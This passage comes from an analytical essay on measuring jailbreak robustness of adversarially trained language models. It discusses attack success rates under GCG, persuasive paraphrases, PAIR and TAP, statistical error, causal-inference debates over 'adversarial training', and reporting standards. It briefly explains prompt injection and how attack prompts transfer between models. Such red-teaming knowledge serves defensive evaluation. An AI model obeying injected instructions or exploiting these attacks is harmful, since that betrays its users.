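where $p$ is the true rate. Take an invented judge with $s=0.9$ and $f=0.05$. A model with a true ASR of 50% would score 47.5%, which is nearly right, but a model that never gives a harmful answer would score 5%. The most robust models are therefore the ones for which false alarms matter most, and a difference between 2% and 5% may come entirely from the judge.

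### Temperature and repeated attempts

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, it always picks the most probable one, so repeating a prompt gives the same answer. Users often talk to models at higher temperatures, where a model that refuses once may comply on the next attempt.

Dékány and colleagues took GCG prompts for the MixAT version of Llama 3 and sampled ten answers to each at several temperatures. The average ASR barely changed with temperature, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten rose. Both can be true because an average doesn't show how successes are spread over the prompts. Suppose the average is 10%. If one prompt in ten always works and the others never do, ten attempts still succeed on only 10% of prompts. If every prompt works 10% of the time, they succeed on

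$$1-(1-0.1)^{10}\approx 65\%$$

of prompts. At temperature zero, only the first case is possible.

The number of attempts may also explain some disagreements about persuasive paraphrases. *HarmBench* reports that they succeeded 24.3% of the time against R2D2, using five persuasion strategies, while *MixAT* reports 65% with ten. The rates in *MixAT* are all multiples of 2.5%, whereas averaging over ten paraphrases of each request would give finer steps. The researchers therefore apparently scored each of the 40 requests once, presumably as a success if any paraphrase worked. If so, the 65% is closer to what a persistent attacker achieves, and the 24.3% to what a single attempt achieves. Nguyen and colleagues found that the arrangement of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks, which is another reason to report how attempts were made.

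Shared code would remove some of these differences. To make their results easier to reproduce, Hu and colleagues took their attacks from AdversariaLLM, a toolbox that Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues published in 2025. Research groups would still have to agree on the requests, the judge and the number of attempts.

### Sampling error with 40 requests

The 40 requests stand in for all the harmful requests that someone might make. If they were a random sample, the standard error of a measured rate $p$ from $n$ requests would be

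$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 7.9 points for 40 requests, 5 for 100 and 2.5 for 400. A measured 50% from 40 requests is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 65%. The error is smaller near 0% and 100%, but if none of 40 requests succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. For example, against Zephyr trained with MixAT, direct requests, PAP, TAP, PAIR and AutoDAN all failed on the first 40 requests, but at least one of them succeeded on 6.7% of all 240.

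The squared standard error of the difference between two models is the sum of their squared standard errors. A difference of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to come from the choice of requests alone. The table shows this calculation for some comparisons between trained models. Each comparison uses 40 requests, except the last, which uses 100.

| Comparison | ASRs (%) | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
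|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on Zephyr: PAP-AT and CAT | 55 and 12.5 | 42.5 | 9.4 |
| PAP on Zephyr: CAT and PAP-AT | 25 and 2.5 | 22.5 | 7.3 |
| GCG on Zephyr: MixAT without and with GCG training | 12.5 and 2.5 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Worst case on Zephyr: CAT and MixAT | 67.5 and 15 | 52.5 | 9.3 |
| Worst case on Zephyr: PAP-AT and CAT | 77.5 and 67.5 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Worst case on Llama 3: retrained and released LAT | 67.5 and 40 | 27.5 | 10.7 |
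| Worst case on Llama 3: MixAT with GCG and DAT | 77 and 36 | 41 | 6.4 |

The two 10-point gaps could easily be chance. The others are larger than sampling error is likely to produce, but the gap between the LAT models is no larger than the differences between attack runs on a single CAT model. Neither sampling error nor variation between runs is likely to explain MixAT's lead over CAT, since even CAT's best run (40%) was far worse than MixAT's worst (17.5%). These standard errors are only approximate, because both models in a comparison faced the same requests, which usually makes the true error smaller, and the first 40 requests in a list aren't a random sample.

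The contrast between CAT and PAP-AT has better support than any single row, because Dékány and colleagues applied both procedures to six starting models. On average, GCG's success rate is 44 points higher against PAP-AT than against CAT, with a standard error of 8 points calculated from the variation in the gap between models. The success rate of persuasive paraphrases is 24 points higher against CAT than against PAP-AT, also with a standard error of about 8. Each starting model had its own training and attack runs, so these errors also reflect variation from both, although all six models faced the same 40 requests.

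## Whether "adversarially trained" names a well-defined treatment

CAT and PAP-AT are both adversarial training, yet they gave the same six starting models different kinds of robustness, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. This is awkward for the common claim that adversarial training makes language models more robust. The difficulty fits into a short argument:

1. A claim about the effect of a treatment is definite only if all versions of the treatment have the same effect on the outcome, or if the claim names a version or a mix of versions.
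2. Versions of adversarial training have different effects on the attack success rate (ASR).
3. Therefore the claim that adversarial training improves robustness is not definite until someone names the version or the mix.

"Robustness" is as unclear as "adversarially trained" until someone names a test attack. CAT does better than PAP-AT against suffix attacks but usually worse against persuasive paraphrases, so results against one type of attack can't establish which is more robust overall.

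The control can be unclear too. VanderWeele and Hernán allow for versions of the control as well as of the treatment, and point out that some version of the control could be better than some versions of the treatment, even if the treatment is better on average. This could happen if people rarely use the best version of the control. Ordinary refusal training may be such a control. On Llama 3, it sharply cut GCG's success rate in one evaluation, while PAP-AT did not lower that rate at all in another.

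### How much detail is enough

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán raises the same problem about a simpler-sounding question in *Does water kill?* (2016). He argues that the question is too vague to have an answer, and advises adding detail "until no meaningful vagueness remains". Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, a set of slides for a sociology reading group, works through the example using the London cholera epidemic of 1854, in which John Snow deduced that water was causing the deaths. To make "Does drinking water kill?" answerable, Lundberg adds one detail at a time: fresh water, a swig of it, from the Broad Street pump, between 31 August and 10 September. He then specifies that the comparison is drinking only water from other pumps, and that the drinker gets no rehydration treatment if diarrhoea starts.

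One worry is that this process never ends. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* points out that most treatments come in many variations if one looks closely enough. A mother who starts breastfeeding may stop after a week or continue for months, and she may feed at the breast, use a bottle or add some formula. Lundberg thinks that some vagueness is unavoidable even in experiments. In his example, researchers send people a notification to see whether it makes them take a ten-minute walk, but it may arrive on an iPhone, on an Android phone or not at all.

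Training runs also differ in many ways, including the processor, the software version and the order of the examples. If every difference counted as a new treatment, no two research groups could study the same one, and a developer could learn nothing about the next run from a published result.

The usual reply is that only differences that change the outcome matter. The make of phone probably has no effect on whether someone goes for a walk, but it matters whether the notification arrived. For a claim about average ASRs, two versions $k$ and $k'$ can count as the same if

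$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y(1,k)]-\mathbb{E}[Y(1,k')]\,\big|\le\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the largest difference that would be too small to matter for the purpose of the claim. This is much weaker than treatment-variation irrelevance, which requires equal outcomes for every starting model.

The random seed is an example of how this reply applies. Dékány and colleagues' three MixAT runs had the same worst-case ASR but answered very different shares of harmless XSTest requests. On this evidence, researchers can ignore the seed when they report worst-case ASR, but they need more than one run to support a claim about over-refusal. Lundberg notes that irrelevance is a more plausible assumption if it only requires versions to have the same distribution of outcomes. Seeds picked arbitrarily should meet that requirement, so developers can report several runs and how much they vary instead of publishing their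 seeds. CAT and PAP-AT don't meet even this weaker requirement, since GCG's success rate differs between them by 44 percentage points on average.

Nobody knows in advance which differences will matter, so a claim that looks definite today may turn out to be vague when someone discovers another setting that changes the result. An unrecorded setting may be one reason the retrained LAT model seemed less robust than the released one. Such uncertainty is normal in experimental science, and it is no reason to omit a setting that researchers already know is important.

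### Pearl's objection

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, denies that consistency is an assumption that can fail. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (Pearl, 2018) responds to Hernán and Taubman, who had argued that studies of obesity and mortality violate consistency. They argued that the studies do not specify which ways of changing people's body mass index (BMI) they compare, and that different ways of reaching the same BMI may lead to different mortality.

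In Pearl's view, this confuses a state with the means of producing it. He writes $P(\text{death}\mid do(\text{obesity}=x))$ for the probability of death if something set obesity to $x$ and disturbed nothing else. Unlike diet or exercise, this imaginary change has no side effects, so its effect doesn't depend on the method. Consistency is then a theorem of the logic of counterfactuals. He compares obesity to tyre pressure. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, temperature or amount of gas, but we can still talk about how pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride.

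Pearl also argues that such effects are useful. Researchers may be able to vary only cigarette advertising, but they still want to know how smoking affects cancer. That effect is a stable biological fact, whereas people's response to advertising varies from place to place. If smoking had no effect on cancer, no anti-smoking campaign could reduce cancer by reducing smoking.

Pearl's view applies well to a model's parameters, because setting them to particular values $\theta^*$, written $do(\theta=\theta^*)$, is a well-defined intervention. Two people who download the same file have the same model, and its ASR under a fixed attack and fixed settings doesn't depend on how it was trained.

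"Adversarially trained" describes what someone did to a model rather than the state the model is in. CAT and PAP-AT produce models with different parameters and no obvious shared property that could define the treatment. Defining it as the robustness they share would make the claim that adversarial training causes robustness true by definition.

Pearl's treatment of vague actions supports the argument. He concedes that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" gives a range of values instead of a single one, unless one makes further assumptions. "Train the model with CAT or PAP-AT" is such an instruction, and on Zephyr the two options lead to very different GCG success rates. Pearl also allows for a separate operator, $do_a(X=x)$, in which $a$ stands for the means used. This is very close to labelling each outcome with a version of the treatment.

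Lundberg uses graphs to explain Pearl's position, without endorsing it. Hernán worries that the effect of a person's weight on death depends on whether smoking or exercise changed the weight. A graph can show smoking and exercise as causes of both weight and death, which makes them ordinary confounders. On this view, a causal claim is vague only if the graph leaves something out. A graph of adversarial training would need separate variables for the training attack, the loss and the data, because each affects the attack success rate. Researchers have to record the same information whichever side is right about the logic of consistency.

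According to Pearl, VanderWeele considers a hypothetical intervention well defined if its outcome follows from the state of the universe and the laws of nature. Pearl objects that this still leaves the effect of something like temperature in doubt, because a different temperature in a town would also require different winds and air pressure. The standard may suit machine learning better than medicine. A training run comes much closer to meeting it, because the code, data, seed and hardware together largely determine the finished model. The term "adversarial training" alone, however, leaves that model almost entirely unspecified.

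### Spiegelman's case against the assumption

A more practical objection is that researchers can often do without such assumptions. In *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman endorses much of a conference talk in which Spiegelman called Rubin's stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA) "mostly not necessary for valid causal estimation and inference most of the time".

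Gelman describes SUTVA as having two parts. The first is that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and he agrees with Spiegelman that researchers can now model such effects directly. The second is that each treatment has a fixed outcome for each person, though both agree that real outcomes involve chance. SUTVA also rules out hidden versions of a treatment, which neither part covers. A commenter named Brian, who refers to the paper by Knaeble and colleagues as his own, replies that consistency also requires hidden versions to be irrelevant, and that this requirement can fail even when outcomes involve chance.

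The case as Gelman reports it therefore does not refute the first premise. It does support treating the ASR as a distribution over training runs, which is sensible because repeated runs vary so much. Gelman is less sure about Spiegelman's claim that adjusting for pre-treatment differences between people usually doesn't matter. He thinks these adjustments can matter when a treatment's effect varies greatly between people and the sample differs from the population. Adversarial training resembles that situation, since PAP-AT's effect on GCG differed considerably between starting models.

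*Inconsistent consistency* (Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios and colleagues, 2025) evaluates how applied epidemiological research handles the assumption that an intervention is well defined.

### When researchers can ignore versions

Researchers can estimate an average over versions without a record of who received which one. In an observational study, according to VanderWeele and Hernán, the estimate is unbiased only if the researchers account for everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome. This includes anything that influences both whether someone gets the treatment and which version they get. A health plan, for example, may affect whether a patient has surgery and which surgeon operates. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so this problem doesn't arise.

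An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose that large and small companies release equally many models, and that every model without adversarial training has an ASR of 60%. Large companies adversarially train 80% of their models with an expensive procedure that lowers the ASR to 10%. Small companies adversarially train 20% of theirs with a cheap one that lowers it to 50%.

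| Comparison | ASR without training | ASR with training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and untrained models on the market | 60% | 18% | 42 points |
| All models, each trained as its company would train it | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

Four in five trained models come from large companies, so comparing all the models on the market gives too much weight to the expensive procedure. Comparing models within each type of company and then averaging the results gives the correct figure of 30 points. The researcher needs to know only the size of each company, not which procedure it used.

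Knaeble and colleagues make the related point that versions of a treatment can affect the outcome without biasing a study, provided they are not confounded with the treatment. They illustrate confounded versions with invented data about golf. Players who use a putter for their second shot on a short hole finish in two strokes or fewer 10% of the time, compared with 1% for those who use an iron. But players usually putt when the ball is already on the green, so the position of the ball may explain their success. Knaeble and colleagues treat this position as a version of the treatment. They calculate that differences between golfers can't fully account for the association, but that these differences and the position of the ball together could.

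Refusal training, which usually comes packaged with adversarial training, may play a similar role to the position of the ball.

An average over versions is most useful to someone who can't choose the version. VanderWeele and Hernán give the example of a patient who has to decide on surgery without knowing who will operate, and add that a health service can't send every patient to its best surgeon. A company choosing a training procedure needs the effect of each version, because it can pick the version itself and any number of companies can run the same code. Customers who know only that a model is "adversarially trained" are more like the patient, but they would need an average over the models on sale, and published experiments are not a representative sample of those models.

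### When the label comes after the version

In the surgery example, the treatment comes before the version, since a patient is assigned to surgery and then to a surgeon. With adversarial training, the order is often reversed. A developer chooses a loss, some data and an attack, and other people later decide whether the result counts as adversarial training. Lundberg calls this collapsing a detailed treatment into a coarse one, as when a researcher turns hours worked per week into "overwork" by setting a cutoff at 50.

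VanderWeele and Hernán work out what a comparison of such categories means. Let $K$ be the detailed treatment and $A$ the label that people derive from it. If the researcher has accounted for all the common causes $L$ of the detailed treatment and the outcome, the average outcome for a label $a$ is

$$\sum_{l}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}[Y(k)\mid l]\;P(K=k\mid A=a,\,L=l)\;P(L=l).$$

The comparison corresponds to a trial in which each participant receives a random draw from the detailed treatments that currently carry the label. They apply the result to 229 older adults, divided into more and less lonely groups at a score of 35 on a 20-to-80 scale. Greater loneliness predicted a score 2.44 points higher on a 0-to-60 depression scale (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85). They warn that nobody could realistically carry out the corresponding intervention, and that it is hard to know what to adjust for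 when the underlying treatment is unknown.

The same calculation for language models would depend on how people define adversarial training. The Llama 2 chat models were trained on attacks written by humans, so they belong in the adversarially trained group under the broad definition and in the comparison group under the narrow one. Moving them would change both groups' averages.

The distinction also matters for rules about training. VanderWeele and Hernán discuss a study of how much heart disease there would be if everyone exercised at least 30 minutes a day. In one scenario, people who exercised less than that would do exactly 30 minutes. In another, each would do an amount drawn at random from the amounts done by similar people who already met the target. Both scenarios satisfy the rule, but they may produce different amounts of disease.

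If a regulator required adversarial training without saying which kind, the resulting robustness would depend on which procedure developers chose. If CAT and PAP-AT were the only options, developers who wanted to save money would choose PAP-AT, which costs less than half as much on Zephyr, and GCG would succeed 55% of the time. If developers instead split evenly between the two, GCG's average success rate would be about 34%.

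### Whether the direction of the effect is enough

Another objection is that the general claim can be definite even though versions of adversarial training differ. Some philosophers hold that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every way of making it precise. If every version of adversarial training lowered the success rate of every attack, then "adversarial training improves robustness" would be true without specifying the version, much as "surgery leaves a scar" is true without naming the surgeon.

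There is fairly good evidence that adversarial training lowers attack success rates. Dékány and colleagues tested five adversarially trained models alongside the original Zephyr, using seven kinds of request or attack. Of the 35 success rates, 34 were lower than for the original model and one was the same. Across all six starting models, CAT and PAP-AT lowered the success rates of GCG and persuasive paraphrases in 22 of 24 comparisons. The two increases were small enough to be due to chance.

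There are exceptions. For example, AutoDAN's success rate rose sharply after PAP-AT on the larger Qwen model, and Casper and colleagues found that some of their training made trojans harder to remove. So probably not every version lowers every attack's success rate. The claim that most published versions make most attacks on a chat model less successful is definite enough to test, and the comparisons so far support it.

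This weaker claim is of limited use. It compares trained models with untrained ones, so it doesn't show that training on attacks achieved more than refusal training would have. It would also be true of a model that refused every request. An attacker can also switch to whichever attack still works, which is why the worst-case ASRs of CAT and PAP-AT on Zephyr stayed high.

Knowing that adversarial training lowers the attack success rate also isn't enough to compare it with other methods. To conclude that circuit breakers are better, for example, we need to know how much each method lowers the rate, and for adversarial training that depends on which version is used.

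Lundberg also warns that apparent differences between groups of people may really be differences between the treatments they received. Readers may make the same mistake with the two sets of CAT results for Mistral under PAIR, because the shared name makes it look as if only the model had changed and not the training settings.

### What published claims leave open

Research papers usually describe their procedures in enough detail to show what a claim covers. Problems tend to come from the short statements that other people repeat.

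| Claim | What a reader can find out | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| *HarmBench*: adding R2D2 to Zephyr improves robustness to every attack | The training attack, its budget and the tests | How much of the improvement comes from leaving out preference training |
| Zou and colleagues: circuit breakers do better than adversarial training | The tests, and that the trained model is R2D2 | How other versions would do from the same Mistral model |
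| *MixAT*: the worst-case ASR is below 20% | The training attacks, their budgets and the tests | Which starting models the claim covers, since it fails on two of six |
| Meta trained Llama 2 chat on human-written attacks | The source of the prompts and the use of human feedback | How much the attacks contributed to the model's robustness |

The claim that adversarial training makes language models robust is vague, but a definite version fits in one sentence. The evidence supports the claim that after 760 updates of CAT, GCG's success rate against Zephyr 7B fell from 85% to 12.5% on 40 HarmBench requests, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, while the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 50%. Another group could check this by repeating the training and the test. Without a control trained on the same data, though, we can't tell from this result how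 much of the reduction came from the embedding attack.

Adversarial training can also be used against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email. The system may follow these instructions instead of the user's. Suppose a company announces, "We adversarially trained our assistant against prompt injection." That would be true whether the company had trained on a few hundred examples collected once or against an attacker model that adapted every week.

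A definite version, again with invented numbers, might read: "We trained one copy of our assistant on web pages with hidden instructions and another on the same pages without them. An attacker model wrote the instructions and adapted to the assistant every week. Outside testers then made 20 attempts on each of 500 new pages, using their own methods. At least one attempt succeeded on 9% of pages for the first copy and 31% for the second. The two copies completed 94% and 95% of ordinary tasks." A customer could compare those figures with a competitor's if the competitor used a similar test.

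### What to report

Researchers can't report every detail of a training run, but they can report the ones that have changed results before. The cases below suggest a minimum set of details to report.

| What to report | A case in which it mattered |
|---|---|
| The starting model and a comparison model trained without attacks | Refusal training alone achieved most of the improvement against GCG on Llama 3 |
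| The training attack and its budget | GCG succeeded 12.5% of the time against Zephyr after CAT and 55% after PAP-AT |
| When the developer renewed the attacks | MixAT's worst-case ASR on Llama 3 was 25% with renewed attacks and 55% with fixed ones |
| The loss and the harmless training data | Two ways of preserving ordinary behaviour gave LAT models with worst-case ASRs 45 points apart |
| The test attacks, the number of attempts and any overlap with training | MixAT's worst-case ASR was 77% with the inpainting attack and at most 10% without it |
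| The requests and the judge | Two judges put the success of one embedding attack on circuit breakers at 90% and 29% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | R2D2 answered only a third of the harmless XSTest requests |
| The number of training runs and attack runs | The worst-case ASR of one CAT model ranged from 40% to 70% over three attack runs |

A comparison model trained without attacks is probably the most neglected item. It takes little compute to train because it omits the search that makes adversarial training demanding, and it is the only direct way to tell how much the attacks add. *MixAT* and the paper by Hu and colleagues both leave it out.

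### Reasons to keep details secret

Developers have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. The case for withholding is clearest for attack prompts, because some may still work on other models, as many Rainbow Teaming prompts developed against Llama 2 did on Mistral. A company that published its whole training set could help attackers target its competitors' models and its own older ones.

The case for hiding the general type of attack is weaker. An attacker who knew that a developer had trained only on suffixes would know to rewrite the whole prompt instead, but PAIR and TAP did much better than GCG against R2D2 in *HarmBench* without any information about its training. Secrecy about the type of attack might therefore delay a determined attacker only briefly, while customers and researchers could find the gap only by attacking the model themselves.

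Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works, and they keep only the key secret. The comparison with language models is imperfect, because an adversarially trained model has no key to replace after a leak. Developers may reasonably want to keep more private, including exact prompts, the attacker model's weights and unfixed weaknesses. They could show these to outside evaluators in confidence and publish the type of attack, the approximate budget and the test results.

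How much a developer needs to disclose also depends on the claim. "This model resists these attacks at these rates" describes a finished model, so people can test the claim without knowing how the model was trained. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* gives results of this type. "Adversarial training made this model resistant" is a causal claim, and supporting it requires a description of the training and a comparison model. A company that wants to keep its methods secret can make only the first kind of claim.

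Even then, customers need to know whether the test attacks resemble those used in training. R2D2's low ASR under GCG would look excellent to someone who didn't know that it was trained against GCG. A developer can disclose this overlap without publishing the prompts.
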